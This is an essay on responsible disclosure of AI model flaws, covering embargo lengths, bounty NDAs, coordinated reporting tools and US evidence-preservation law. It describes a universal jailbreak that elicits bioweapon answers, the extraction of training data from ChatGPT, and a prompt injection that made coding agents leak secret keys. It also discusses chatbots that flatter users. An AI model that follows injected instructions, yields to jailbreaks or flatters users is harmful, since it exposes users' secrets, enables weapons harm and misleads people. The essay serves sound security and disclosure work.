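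Third, Transluce may give no notice to developers that lack a reasonable disclosure policy with safe harbour, or that have repeatedly retaliated against researchers. Judging by Piao and colleagues' figures, this could apply to a large share of AI companies, though probably to a smaller share of the big model developers. The exception gives companies that want early warning an incentive to improve their policies. The fourth exception covers evaluations in which a binding agreement prevents Transluce from following its usual practice, and the fifth allows it to remove sensitive personal information.

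Under the case-by-case rule, a developer can't know in advance whether it will receive notice, and an evaluator who has a grudge or wants publicity could find a reason not to give it. A fixed rule would be more predictable, but it would have to treat advice to take a dangerous dose the same way as an irritating habit of flattery, which seems worse. The policy has no term about asking the developer to keep the flawed version or its settings, so an evaluator who followed it exactly could still lose the ability to prove the flaw existed.

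### Flattery without a known fix

A researcher might find that a chatbot consistently praises weak business plans more when the user seems emotionally attached to them. The same tendency might appear in every version the researcher can test, with no known way to remove it without making the chatbot worse in other ways.

The first premise is false here because the developer cannot use the quiet period to produce a fix, so most of the argument for silence fails. Meanwhile, users continue to take the praise seriously. If the researcher publishes, users can discount the praise or ask someone else for an opinion. Publication may also bring in other people to work on the problem, which Shevlane and Dafoe count among the benefits of disclosure. Transluce's first factor would also count against advance notice in this case.

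Shevlane and Dafoe treat the lack of a fix as a reason for caution. They are mainly concerned with misuse, where publishing a method that has no remedy may give attackers a lasting advantage. The flattering chatbot has no attacker, so users are almost the only people who can act on the information, and the lack of a fix becomes a reason to publish. It is an argument for secrecy only when someone could use the details to do harm.

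OpenAI could quickly curb GPT-4o's flattery in April 2025 because an update had made the problem worse and the company could restore the previous version. Restoring an older version won't solve the problem when every version flatters people. The researcher should therefore test older snapshots before deciding whether to tell the developer first. If a recent update caused a sharp increase in flattery, the developer may well be able to reverse it and should hear about it immediately.

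Even when no fix exists, a few days' notice can be useful because the developer might spot an error in the method or point out that a setting caused the result. But this notice is a courtesy to improve accuracy, and the researcher has no reason to promise to wait for a repair.

### The dosing chatbot

The first premise probably holds for the dosing chatbot, since even a partial fix would spare some patients a dangerous answer. Whether the second holds depends on the company. The third is weak because no attacker is waiting for the details.

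Suppose 1,000 people a day ask the chatbot about doses and 15 percent, or 150, get a dangerous answer. A public warning that persuaded 5 percent of the 1,000 not to ask would prevent 7.5 dangerous answers a day. A repair that removed 90 percent of the failures would prevent 135. On these invented numbers, making the repair one day earlier prevents as many dangerous answers as 18 days of warnings.

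So the tester should tell the developer quickly. It would be reasonable to spend a day or two running reworded questions first to get a baseline, but a month would be hard to justify. The same figures are also a reason not to delay publication for long. If the developer is slow and publicity would speed it up by even a few days, publishing could prevent more harm than anything else the tester can do. Even if publicity would not make the developer act faster, publishing still warns some patients and lets other researchers try to repeat the trials before the system changes.

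The best objection to publishing on the same day is that a hasty warning might mislead patients. Patients who give up on the named chatbot may turn to one that nobody has tested. Failure rates varied widely among the chatbots in Healey and colleagues' insulin study, so switching could easily make matters worse. A warning should therefore tell people to ask a pharmacist as well as to avoid the product. The tester might also give the developer a short time to check the results. The tester can take both precautions without agreeing to stay silent until the developer is ready.

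### A jailbreak that works on every model

Suppose a researcher discovers a short piece of text that gets every major model to answer questions it would normally refuse, including questions about biological weapons. If the text were published, anyone could copy it and use it. Developers may be able to block it, at least in its original form. The third premise is very strong in this case, and telling developers before the public is clearly right.

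Any developer the researcher leaves out stays exposed, but telling more developers makes a leak more likely. If the researcher told 28 companies, as in the *Whisper Leak* case, and each had an independent 1 percent chance of leaking the text, the chance of at least one leak would be 1 − 0.99^28, or about 25 percent. That risk might still be acceptable, since attackers may find the text themselves. But it is a reason to start with the developers that have the most capable models and the best record of acting on reports, and to send the others only what they need to repair their own systems.

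Waiting for every developer would be a mistake, because some may never reply. The *Whisper Leak* researchers gave the companies that were willing to act time to do so, then published. That works less well for a jailbreak on this scale, because downloaded copies of open-weight models may stay vulnerable long after every hosted service has blocked the text. Transluce's first exception would let it withhold such a text from the public indefinitely while still disclosing that the weakness exists.

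Sceptics would then have to take the researcher's word for it, a problem that publication normally solves. A government institute or another trusted evaluator could repeat the test in private and confirm the result. That is less open than ordinary science, but the public would still learn that the safeguards had failed, without being told how to get past them.

### A common system for reports

Warning so many companies one by one is a heavy burden on a finder. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) proposes a common system in which finders use a standard report, developers accept reports of a broad range of flaws and protect testers with safe harbour, and new infrastructure passes reports to everyone affected.

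In Longpre and Appel's summary of the proposal, the standard report records the system, the test times, the steps to reproduce the flaw and any policy it violates. The finder sends it to a Disclosure Coordination Center, which forwards it to the relevant model developers, data suppliers, hosting services, app makers and government agencies. Nadine Farid Johnson of the Knight First Amendment Institute, a US free-speech organisation, notes that the paper also recommends that governments favour AI systems evaluated by outsiders when deciding which to buy. That could give developers a commercial reason to take part.

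Longpre and colleagues have since built part of this system in FLARE-AI, an open-source reporting tool. They surveyed 12 existing systems and found that eight coordinated with other organisations after receiving a report. They also consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations and learned that many AI researchers did not know about the reporting channels at OpenAI and Anthropic. A policy of contacting the developer first is of limited use if researchers cannot find out how.

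FLARE-AI begins with three yes-or-no questions: whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether a malicious person could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. If it does, the tool directs the finder to the proper authorities, because even possessing the evidence may be a crime. Otherwise, the answers determine which further questions appear. Only six fields are required, though a detailed report can have up to 30. The finder can then download the report or send it to several developers, security agencies and incident databases at once.

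For the dosing tester, this would mean describing the trials once and choosing who receives the description. It would do less to ensure that anyone responds. Longpre and colleagues have tested how easily people can use the tool, but have not yet measured whether it leads to more reports or faster fixes. A central collection of unrepaired flaws would also attract attackers. FLARE-AI reduces that risk by not storing reports on its own servers by default, but every recipient still has a copy to protect.

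Recipients told the team that they also need to know whether a finder has published the flaw or is about to, since this affects how urgently they must act. Of the existing forms, only those from Google and CERT, a body that coordinates software vulnerability reports, include this question. Under the 2025 proposal, the coordination centre would decide how long to keep sensitive flaws private and help settle developers' requests for more time.

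## Embargo length and terms

A finder who agrees to delay publication must still settle how long the embargo lasts and who can end it. An embargo gives the developer time to repair a flaw before attackers learn about it, which benefits users if the repair arrives in time. The finder gains some influence, because a developer that expects publication on a known date has a reason to respond. Most of the harm falls on users who would have stopped relying on the product if they had known about the flaw.

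### Who sets the date

Project Zero, a Google team that looks for vulnerabilities in widely used software, sets its own deadline and states it in each report. Google's researchers had let vendors choose the date for more than a decade, but many fixes took over six months and some never came (Google Project Zero, 2019). Of 1,927 flaws the team reported between February 2015 and July 2025, vendors fixed 1,629 within 90 days and another 238 within a 14-day grace period. Project Zero published the other 60 without a fix. Nobody ran the old and new policies side by side, so these figures can't show how much the deadline speeds vendors up, but vendors can evidently meet a deadline most of the time.

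Other finders negotiate the length of the embargo. In spring 2026 the researcher Hyunwoo Kim agreed on a five-day embargo with Linux distributions so that they could prepare patches together, according to The Decoder's *AI turns patches into working exploits in 30 minutes*. A negotiated embargo can fit the flaw better than a fixed rule, but a finder who has named no fallback date has little leverage if the developer keeps asking for more time. Transluce combines the two approaches, with a usual limit of 60 days that both sides can agree to extend.

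Some bounty programmes accept reports only from finders who have signed a non-disclosure agreement (NDA), and the developer then decides whether they may ever publish. A finder who breaks an NDA may face a lawsuit rather than just the loss of goodwill that follows breaking an informal agreement.

### Ninety, fourteen and sixty days

| Policy | Usual wait before publication | Purpose of the wait |
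|---|---|---|
| Project Zero, ordinary flaw | 90 days, or 30 days after a timely fix | Writing the patch, then installing it |
| Project Zero, flaw under attack | 7 days, or 30 days after a timely fix | Emergency repair, then installation |
| Open-source distributors' list | At most 14 days, preferably under 7 | Packaging a fix that ideally exists already |
| Transluce, vulnerability in a public system | At most 60 days | Repair by the developer |

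Under Google Project Zero's 90+30 policy, if a vendor releases a patch on day 47, the team publishes the details on day 77. The team added the 30 days in 2021. The year before, it had published on day 90 no matter when the fix arrived, hoping that vendors who wanted more time for users to install fixes would patch sooner. Willis (2021) reports that patch times did not shift significantly and that vendors still worried about users who had not yet updated. Willis expected to shorten the periods to 84 and 28 days in 2022, partly because a deadline set in whole weeks rarely falls on a weekend. The team was still using 90 days in November 2026.

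Most vendors on Google Project Zero's current list needed less time. Its public log of recent reports, *Reporting Transparency*, showed 57 closed reports on 3 November 2026, half of them closed within 42 days. The makers of FreeType, a font library, fixed one flaw on the day they heard of it, while the chip designer Imagination took 101 days to fix another. The median slightly understates how long vendors take because it leaves out reports that are still open. Six of those had passed their deadline, and five of the six concerned Google's own Android or Pixel products.

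The distributors' list is a private mailing list for people who package Linux and similar operating systems. Its 14-day embargo limit is less strict than it looks because the period normally starts late in the process of fixing a flaw. The list's rules, in Openwall's *Operating system distribution security contact lists*, advise finders to tell the software's own developers first so that a fix is ready to package. For flaws in the Linux kernel, finders must wait for the fix before they write to the list. In *linux-distros list policy and Linux kernel, again*, an Openwall developer who writes as Solar Designer (2023) conceded that 14 days might not always be enough to prepare a fix, especially for flaws in processors.

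Openwall also forbids list members from deploying undocumented fixes for their customers during an embargo, since anyone who studies such a fix may work out the flaw. AI developers face no such rule and can patch a hosted model unannounced while the finder is still keeping the flaw secret.

### When nobody has to install the fix

Project Zero's 120 days cover writing the patch and getting people to install it. Installation takes almost no time with a hosted model, so there is little reason for the last 30 days. The finder may still want a few days after the fix to test it, and may need longer if competitors' models share the flaw. Parameter's report on shared ChatGPT links roughly followed this pattern. OpenAI had a fix in place after eight days, and the vulnerability became public five days later.

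Writing the fix can still take months. In the *Whisper Leak* case, companies that controlled their own servers needed two to four months to deal with a weakness in their network traffic. Transluce's 60 days therefore seems a reasonable outer limit for a security vulnerability in a hosted model, provided the finder publishes sooner if the fix comes sooner. Ninety days would have accommodated a slower company in that case, but it would also have put less pressure on the faster ones.

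In 2025 Project Zero began a trial of early notices. Within about a week of reporting a flaw, it names the vendor, the product, the date of the report and the deadline, but gives no technical details. Willis (2025) wanted to alert companies that build the flawed component into their own products, and acknowledged that the notices may bring "unwelcome noise and attention" to vendors with no such customers. Developers of hosted models often have no such customers to alert, since only the developers can apply the fix. A notice would still help outsiders by putting the date of the report on record before the developer changed anything.

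For the dosing chatbot, the closest precedent is Google's seven-day rule for flaws under attack. Google's reason for the rule is that each day without disclosure and a patch means more compromised devices or accounts. The chatbot has no attackers, but at a hypothetical 150 dangerous answers a day, it would give 1,050 in a week and 13,500 in 90 days if nobody repaired it. Publication would prevent only some of them, but it is hard to see what the tester would gain by waiting the other 83 days.

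If no fix exists, waiting for one makes little sense. When a vendor tells Google Project Zero that it can't or won't repair a flaw, the team publishes the details and treats the flaw as an ordinary bug. The team says this has made vendors assess reports more carefully. The same rule suits a chatbot's tendency to flatter people if it persists in every version, but not the text of a jailbreak that helps people build weapons, which will be just as dangerous after a 90-day embargo.

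### Training data from ChatGPT

In July 2023 researchers at Google DeepMind and several universities noticed ChatGPT responding oddly to a certain kind of prompt. They went on to recover more than ten thousand passages of its training data for about $200 in fees (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2023, *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*). They counted a passage only if at least 50 tokens in a row matched text already on the internet. One answer contained a real email address and phone number.

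According to the group's blog post, *Extracting Training Data from ChatGPT*, a team member saw the first strange answers on 11 July, and the team found on 31 July that the answers matched a public dataset. The researchers sent OpenAI a draft of the paper on 30 August and published on 28 November, 90 days later, a wait they described as standard. They had borrowed the period from software security, although ChatGPT users would not have to install a fix.

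Nasr and colleagues note that several other researchers found the same exploit in early August, before the team contacted OpenAI, and that at least one posted about it on Twitter. Those researchers did not realise that the model was reproducing training data. So for most of the embargo the team was withholding an explanation of behaviour that was already partly public, and an attacker who had read the posts might have worked out that explanation.

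The blog post distinguishes between an exploit and the vulnerability behind it. OpenAI could have blocked this exploit by filtering certain inputs and outputs or by training the model to refuse the prompt. The vulnerability is that the model memorises training text and can be made to recite it, and a filter doesn't remove the memorised text from the model. Two years later, *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from Aligned, Production Language Models* (Nasr, Rando and colleagues, 2025) used two new attacks to recover thousands of training examples from popular commercial models.

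The ninety-day embargo was probably longer than OpenAI needed to build a filter, but far too short to fix the underlying weakness. A month might have worked as well, though it is hard to know from outside how many variants OpenAI had to check. Publication also warned other companies against training models on private data without extreme safeguards, which no filter could do, and each month of delay gave them another month to train models that way.

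### "Comment and Control"

The security engineer Aonan Guan and two researchers at Johns Hopkins University found that prompt injection could make three AI coding agents leak secret keys and access tokens. The agents work inside GitHub, Microsoft's service for storing and sharing code. The team reported the problem to Anthropic, Google and GitHub between October 2025 and February 2026, and Guan published it on 15 April 2026 under the name "Comment and Control". All three companies confirmed the findings. The table is based on SecurityWeek's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection*.

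| Company | Bounty | Response | Guan's assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | $100 | Rated the flaw critical and disabled one tool | The agent still has more tools than it needs |
| Google | $1,337 | Added instructions to the system prompt | The agent's tools are unchanged |
| GitHub | $500 | Called it a known architectural limitation | The shared design weakness remains |

Guan thinks the attack still works in principle against Anthropic's agent, but did not attempt a full bypass after the fix. Two of the companies blocked a particular route of attack but kept the design that allowed it, as with ChatGPT's training data.

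When Lyons (2026) reported the case in *Agents hooked into GitHub can steal creds* on the day of publication, none of the three companies had assigned a CVE or published an advisory. SecurityWeek later added details of the fixes to its article, but no CVE number. Microsoft had defended its refusal of a CVE for the Copilot logging flaw by saying that customers had nothing to install. That defence does not apply here, because customers choose which version of the connecting software they use, even though the model runs on the company's servers. Guan told Lyons that some users were certainly pinned to a vulnerable version, and The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties, then kept quiet* also reports that people on older versions did not know of the risk. Pinning helps researchers repeat experiments, but it kept these customers exposed, and a CVE would have let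 their security tools flag the old version.

CVEs are less useful for flaws that a developer can fix entirely on its own servers, because nobody needs to be told to update. But an entry would still give the flaw a public number and a date, so a customer affected in March could find out in June what had happened.

Under Project Zero's rule, a finder may publish as soon as a vendor declines to fix the flaw. Guan could therefore have published when GitHub called the flaw a limitation, but the same pattern worked against all three agents, so publication would have exposed Anthropic's and Google's customers too. When several developers share a flaw, one that declines to fix it shouldn't set the publication date for the others.

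### When many people can find the same bug

Embargoes protect users only while attackers don't know about the flaw. Project Zero noted years ago that attackers regularly find the same bugs as researchers, and AI has made that far more common. The Next Web's *AI is flooding bug bounties* reports that Microsoft paid 562 researchers in its latest bounty year, up from 344, while Apple capped how many bugs one researcher can file.

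On 28 April 2026 Jeremy Stanley, who handles vulnerability reports for the cloud software project OpenStack, asked the oss-security mailing list how to handle bugs that researchers find with language models. He was tempted to assume that anyone else could find the same bugs, and to "give up trying to pretend" that an embargo had any point. He also worried that AI companies might train on prompts describing secret bugs and so reveal the bugs to other users.

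Dahlman (2026), in *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, defended embargoes. In response to the worry about training, he said that developers take far longer than 14 days to train a large model. He thought the risk of rediscovery depended on how the bug was found, since anyone can run a small model on a home computer, but not everyone can pay for a search costing tens of thousands of dollars. His main argument was that AI has made bugs easier to find without making them equally easy to fix, and that dropping the embargo would interrupt maintainers without giving them more people to do the work.

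In the same thread, the open-source developer Willy Tarreau (2026) took the opposite view. He argued that embargoes now work against security because users stay exposed to anyone lucky enough to find the same problem. A determined person could find it by running a small model several times. Tarreau now removes needless detail from the description of a fix, then merges the fix and releases it at once.

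Bachmeyer (2026), also in that thread, cited some evidence from Clemens Lang, who works on cryptography for Red Hat's version of Linux. Lang had said that independent groups using language models were reporting the same bug while it was under embargo. Bachmeyer concluded that maintainers should treat such bugs as already public, because secrecy slows the patch and an attacker who finds the bug with the same tool will not report it.

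A participant posting as ROI AI objected that public reports help attackers and put pressure on maintainers. The participant had sent OpenStack about a dozen bugs, and no one had called any of them a duplicate. In a message that Bachmeyer quoted, the participant also said they would not have reported one serious bug if they had known OpenStack would make it public. Bachmeyer suspected that a language model was writing these replies. The objection deserves an answer either way, because maintainers may receive fewer reports if every report is published immediately.

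The Decoder gives two examples of rediscovery. The security analyst Himanshu Anand reported a flaw in an online shop and learned that he was the eleventh person to do so in six weeks. Kim's five-day embargo ended within hours, after other people independently found and published the same class of flaw. No distribution had a patch ready, and Microsoft confirmed attacks within a day.

In Anand's case, there were ten earlier reports in 42 days, or about 0.24 a day. If one attacker finds the flaw for every 20 honest reporters, attackers find it at a rate of about 0.012 a day. If they also find it independently, the chance that at least one does so within *T* days is 1 − e^(−0.012*T*), which is about 8 percent for a week, 15 percent for two weeks and 66 percent for 90 days. The ratio of one to 20 is a guess, and this bug was unusually easy to find. For a flaw that is very expensive to find, the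 rate might be a hundredth as high, which would make the 90-day risk about 1 percent.

Dahlman and Tarreau are partly talking about different bugs. Dahlman is right that hard-to-find bugs can stay secret for a while, and Tarreau is right that easy-to-find ones can't. Neither position supports a uniform 90-day embargo. A new model can also suddenly make a hard-to-find bug easy to find. ProPublica quotes an engineer asking whether, if a model came out on 1 June, "on June 2 the adversaries will have our bugs".

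The dilemma is milder for hosted models. Anand turned public React patches into a working attack in 30 minutes, but a fix on a company's own servers gives attackers no code to compare. Developers can fix the flaw at once and say little, as Tarreau does, but that is a silent update unless somebody later publishes what happened. The risk of rediscovery is therefore a better argument for a short embargo on a hosted model than for none.

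### Bounties that forbid publication

Barton-Cooper and Gleave quote disclosure rules from the programmes in which Anthropic and OpenAI pay for jailbreaks related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic's participants may not disclose jailbreaks or vulnerabilities, "even resolved ones", without its express consent. OpenAI's NDA covers "all prompts, completions, findings, and communications". Neither rule clearly allows a finder to warn a competitor whose model has the same weakness.

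The subject matter explains much of these restrictions. A working jailbreak for weapons questions could do enormous harm, and no developer wants to rely on a stranger to keep it secret. But a ban on publishing the prompt would address that danger, so also banning any mention that the safeguards failed, even once they have been fixed, mainly protects the developer's reputation.

Open-ended silence does more damage with a hosted model than with installed software. Other people can still find an installed program's flaw in an old copy, but once a developer has patched a hosted model, the silenced finder may be the only outsider who knows the flaw existed or has a record of it. An embargo with an end date still lets the developer patch quietly in the first week, but the developer knows that an account will appear on that date and that its own account will have to match.

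Developers can offer better terms and have done so under pressure. After the US government reportedly caused access to Claude Fable 5 to be suspended over a cyber jailbreak, Anthropic opened an unpaid channel for reporting such jailbreaks that requires no NDA. Finders may tell other affected companies, and may publish once they have coordinated the timing with Anthropic. "Coordinated" is still a little vague, and a fixed latest date for publication would make the promise firmer. In May 2026 Anthropic also relaxed the confidentiality terms of Glasswing so that its participants, about 50 companies and the Pentagon, could share findings with other security teams and the public. Tech Brew's *The Mythos black box opens* reports that the participants themselves had originally asked for confidentiality.

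Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose that an NDA should cover full prompts and harmful outputs, but let finders describe their work in general terms once the developer has fixed the flaw or a reasonable period has passed. They would also let finders inform governments and other affected developers at any time. Without the time limit, a developer that never fixed the flaw would never have to allow even a general description. Before signing, a finder who is offered a bounty should ask for that limit to be stated as a number of days from the report.

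## Duties to preserve evidence in lawsuits and official investigations

An embargo depends on agreement, so a finder who has only a developer's goodwill cannot make the company keep an old version of its model. A person harmed by the model may be in a stronger position, because in US federal courts a company that should expect a lawsuit has a duty to preserve relevant evidence, even before anyone sues. Lawyers call the loss or destruction of such evidence spoliation.

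### When the duty begins

The duty to preserve evidence begins when a party knows, or reasonably should know, that litigation is coming. A claim letter or a demand can be enough, according to Subject to Inquiry, a blog from the law firm McGuireWoods. The party must then suspend routine deletion of anything relevant. Judges determine the starting date afterwards from the circumstances, so neither side can be sure of it in advance.

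The tester's report of 30 dangerous dosing answers might not trigger the duty, because the tester was not injured and has no claim, and most bug reports never lead to a lawsuit. If a patient followed one of those answers, ended up in hospital and sent a letter seeking compensation, that letter very probably would trigger the duty.

The duty to preserve evidence applies to both sides, including the patient. ChatGPT deletes a conversation within 30 days of the user's request. A patient who deletes an upsetting chat and first speaks to a lawyer six weeks later may have lost the best record of what the chatbot advised.

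### What counts as electronic evidence

Rule 34 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure governs what each side can demand from the other. It covers documents and "electronically stored information", including data in any medium from which someone can obtain information. Chat logs clearly qualify. Weights, system prompts and classifier settings should also qualify, since they are stored data, although the best-known disputes so far have been about logs. The rule lets a party ask to test or sample the material as well as copy it, so a litigant could ask to run the old model, which would be much more useful than just receiving its weights.

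A party only has to produce evidence in its "possession, custody, or control". The developer of a hosted model has nearly all the evidence. A pharmacy chain that built an assistant on that model has its own prompts and logs. If its contract lets it retrieve usage data from the developer, a court may decide that it controls that data too, but it cannot produce weights it never held. A patient who used the pharmacy's assistant should therefore write to both companies.

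### What a court can do about lost evidence

Rule 37(e) sets out the consequences when electronic evidence disappears. A judge has to answer yes to three questions before acting under it:

1. Should the party have preserved the information because it expected a lawsuit or was already in one?
2. Did the information disappear because the party failed to take reasonable steps to keep it?
3. Is it impossible to restore or replace the information through further discovery, the process in which each side obtains evidence from the other?

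If the loss has harmed the other side, the judge may order measures "no greater than necessary to cure the prejudice", such as letting the jury hear about the loss. Harsher measures require a finding that the party intended to deprive its opponent of the evidence. In that case the judge may tell the jury to presume that the evidence was unfavourable, or end the case in the opponent's favour.

Before December 2015, several federal appeals courts allowed that presumption even for negligence. *Rule 37(e)* (2015), a *Judicature* article, explains that the current rule ended this for electronic information but did not change the law on physical evidence. The rule now requires what Allman (2024) calls "specific intent". So in some parts of the country, a company that carelessly scraps a crashed car could face a harsher penalty than one that carelessly overwrites a chatbot.

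Suppose the developer receives the injured patient's letter on Monday, and on Wednesday an engineer fixes the chatbot by overwriting its system prompt. The duty to preserve evidence had already begun, and saving the old prompt, a page of text, would have been a reasonable step. But the engineer was trying to protect patients, so a judge would probably find no intent to deprive anyone of evidence. The jury might then hear that the prompt was missing, but the judge would not tell jurors to presume it was unfavorable to the developer. If the engineer had overwritten the prompt a week before the letter arrived, and the company had no other reason to expect a claim, the patient would have no remedy under Rule 37(e).

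The third question can work against testers who keep careful records. A developer could argue that a tester's 200 saved answers replace the lost version, and better records make that argument more persuasive. The argument is only partly right, because saved answers can't show how the lost version would have responded to a new question.

### A letter that warns the developer and binds it

A litigant can use these rules to protect both other people and the evidence. One letter can describe the flaw in enough detail for the developer to repair it, state that the sender expects to bring a claim, and ask the developer to preserve specified records. The developer could then hardly argue that it was unaware of the danger or did not expect a lawsuit. If it destroyed the old version after receiving the letter, a judge would find it easier to infer intent.

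The letter can say that the developer may repair the system immediately if it first saves a copy of what it changes. It should not ask the developer to leave the flawed chatbot running. For the dosing chatbot, the most important items to save are the patient's conversations, the records of which model produced each reply, and the system prompt, classifier settings and weights in use that week.

Such a letter has less force than a court order, and the sender cannot expand the developer's duty by demanding everything it has. The developer only has to take reasonable steps, so a request for one week's configuration is more likely to succeed than a request for all records since the company's founding. If the developer refuses or does not reply, the litigant can file suit and ask a judge to order preservation.

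The tester has no legal claim and should not pretend to have one, but can truthfully tell the developer that patients may already have followed the dangerous advice. This gives the developer a reason to expect claims from those patients, though it is uncertain whether that would trigger the duty to preserve evidence.

### Why a repair does not count as an admission

A developer might hesitate to patch a chatbot during a dispute for fear that a jury would treat the patch as an admission of fault. Rule 407 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, *Subsequent Remedial Measures*, addresses that fear. If a measure taken after an injury would have made that injury less likely, the other side cannot use it to prove negligence, other culpable conduct, a defect in a product or its design, or the need for a warning.

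For example, if a patient takes a dangerous dose on 1 March and the developer adds a dosing classifier on 10 March, the patient cannot use the classifier to prove that the chatbot was defective. But if the developer argues that no such safeguard was feasible, the judge may let the patient use the classifier to show that it was. The judge may also admit evidence of a repair to challenge a witness's credibility or to settle a dispute about ownership or control. If the developer and the pharmacy chain each deny having controlled the system prompt, evidence of which one changed it could help settle the dispute.

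According to a 1997 committee note reproduced in the U.S. Code (2010), the rule covers only changes made after the injury. It would therefore not cover the 10 March repair if a second patient took bad advice on 15 March because the classifier missed a reworded question. That patient could use the repair as evidence that the developer knew about the danger.

Rule 407 limits what a jury may hear about a repair, but it does not relieve a company of its duty to preserve what the repair replaced. The old version, the tests run on it and the staff emails about it can all still be used as evidence. If anything, the rule makes the old version more important, because the patient cannot use the patch to prove the defect and has to prove it from the chatbot as it was on 1 March.

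State courts can apply different rules. California has a similar provision, but its supreme court held in *Ault v. International Harvester* (1974) that it does not apply to strict liability claims, where the plaintiff need not prove carelessness. A developer facing such a claim in California can be less sure that evidence of its patch will be kept from the jury. It still has good reasons to patch, since leaving a known danger in place would injure more people and bring more lawsuits.

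### The order to keep ChatGPT's logs

A court in New York applied the duty to preserve evidence to an AI developer in *In re OpenAI*, a set of copyright cases. The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023, and other news organisations brought similar suits. The news organisations wanted ChatGPT's output logs to find out how often it reproduced their articles. In January 2025 they complained that OpenAI was deleting some of the logs. Magistrate Judge Ona Wang refused to order the company to keep everything, but asked whether it could separate or anonymise the chats that users wanted deleted.

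Four months later, OpenAI still had not told her whether it would do so without an order. Wang (2025), in *In re OpenAI, Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation*, therefore directed the company on 13 May to "preserve and segregate all output log data that would otherwise be deleted". The order covered future deletions, including any that users had requested or privacy laws might require.

The next day, OpenAI (2025) objected in a letter to the judge that the order would make it disregard legal, contractual, regulatory and ethical commitments to hundreds of millions of people. It also thought the order unnecessary, because it was already keeping tens of billions of conversations. The privacy objection was serious, because someone who had asked ChatGPT about an illness and then deleted the chat had nothing to do with the Times and had good reason to expect the chat to disappear.

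In a second order on 16 May, Wang (2025) declined to reconsider. OpenAI's argument depended on the deleted chats being much like the ones it kept, and she was not convinced that they were. At the January hearing she had described a user who gets Times articles through ChatGPT, hears about the lawsuit and asks OpenAI to delete everything. If many users did that, the remaining logs would be misleading. Suppose users delete 10,000 of a million chats, and copied articles appear in 100 of the deleted chats and 100 of the remaining 990,000. Anyone who samples only the surviving chats will estimate a rate of about 1 in 10,000, when the true rate is twice that.

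Wang left open whether the burden on OpenAI was proportionate. At a hearing on 27 May, she told the company that the order was "not forever" and that the data would not become public, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judge Seeks to Allay OpenAI Privacy Concerns in Copyright Case* (2025). A later order in *Daily News LP v. Microsoft* records that she also endorsed OpenAI's suggestion to sample both groups of chats and compare how often the plaintiffs' material appeared, which was a sensible way to replace speculation with evidence.

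OpenAI took its objection to the district judge, Sidney Stein, and called the order sweeping and unprecedented in its June filing, *The New York Times Company v. Microsoft Corporation* (2025). Stein upheld the order on 26 June. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025) reports that he thought it a "permissible inference" that some users would delete chats because they might be using ChatGPT to infringe copyright.

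The two sides later negotiated an end to the order, and the court approved their agreement on 9 October 2025, according to *New York Federal Court's OpenAI Discovery Orders Provide Key Insights For Companies* (Maatman, Donoho and Ryan, 2025). OpenAI no longer had to save chats deleted after 26 September. It still had to keep the data it had already saved, with an exception for requests from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom, and to continue preserving data from listed accounts. The broad order therefore lasted about four and a half months, although some users' deleted chats have been stored for much longer.

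### Handing over the logs

In November 2025 Wang ordered OpenAI to give the news organisations 20 million anonymised ChatGPT logs, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Produce 20 Million ChatGPT User Logs in Copyright Suit* (2025). OpenAI had offered to produce only the conversations that involved the plaintiffs' work. Wang rejected this because other conversations could be relevant to OpenAI's defence of fair use, a doctrine that permits some copying without permission. Data Privacy and Security Insider's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026) lists three privacy protections that satisfied her: the reduction from tens of billions of logs to 20 million, the removal of identifying details, and a standing order restricting how the parties may use the evidence. Stein affirmed her decision in early January 2026. ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation*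 quotes his finding that her rulings were "neither clearly erroneous nor contrary to law".

The dispute escalated on 9 July 2026, when the News Plaintiffs (2026) asked the court to sanction OpenAI for allegedly misrepresenting its ability to search its training data. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *OpenAI faces discovery sanctions motion by New York Times* (2026) quotes their claim that a two-year effort to hide this ability came to light only when an OpenAI witness testified for a second time. A lawyer for the Daily News accused the company of "hiding and destroying evidence", according to AsiaOne's *News outlets urge a judge to sanction OpenAI* (2026). OpenAI called the allegations blatantly false and said it was defending its users' privacy. No ruling on the motion had become public by early December.

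These orders covered conversations, not the models themselves. A litigant who wants an old model kept would have an easier argument than the Times did in one respect, because old system prompts and classifier settings normally contain no private customer information, such as medical questions. The privacy objection that dominated this case would therefore mostly not apply. Weights can contain memorised personal text, but the developer could store them without giving anyone else a copy. The developer would more likely object to the cost or the risk to its trade secrets, and judges already use protective orders to protect trade secrets.

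### The "hacking" charge and lawyers' test prompts

Litigants can also create evidence by testing the system themselves. The Times did this before suing, and attached to its complaint 100 examples of GPT-4 reproducing passages from its articles. In a motion to dismiss in February 2024, OpenAI alleged that the Times had "paid someone to hack OpenAI's products". It said the examples had taken tens of thousands of attempts and relied on deceptive prompts that broke its terms of use. The Times's lawyer, Ian Crosby, replied that the newspaper had simply used OpenAI's products to look for evidence of copying.

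"Hack" was a poor word for typing prompts into a public product. OpenAI's point about the number of attempts was better. If the 100 examples had taken 20,000 attempts, the success rate would have been 0.5 percent, and that would measure only prompts designed to extract articles, not how often ordinary readers got them. For copyright, one copied article may still matter. In the dosing case, a plaintiff who hid thousands of safe answers would badly mislead a jury about the danger.

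OpenAI also described the behaviour as a bug it had committed to addressing. A litigant who publishes test results in a complaint should expect the developer to fix whatever produced them, and should finish essential tests before filing. By then the developer is in a lawsuit and has a duty to preserve what it changes.

Another copyright case, *Tremblay v. OpenAI*, dealt with whether plaintiffs must disclose tests that did not support their claim. A group of authors alleged that ChatGPT could summarise their books, and their complaint included examples that their lawyers had obtained. OpenAI asked for all the lawyers' prompts and ChatGPT's answers, and a magistrate judge in California ordered the authors to produce them in June 2024. In August, District Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín reversed that part of the order. She treated the prompts as opinion work product, material that reflects a lawyer's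 thinking about a case and that opponents can rarely obtain. The authors had to disclose the prompts and account settings behind the examples in their complaint, but not the unsuccessful attempts.

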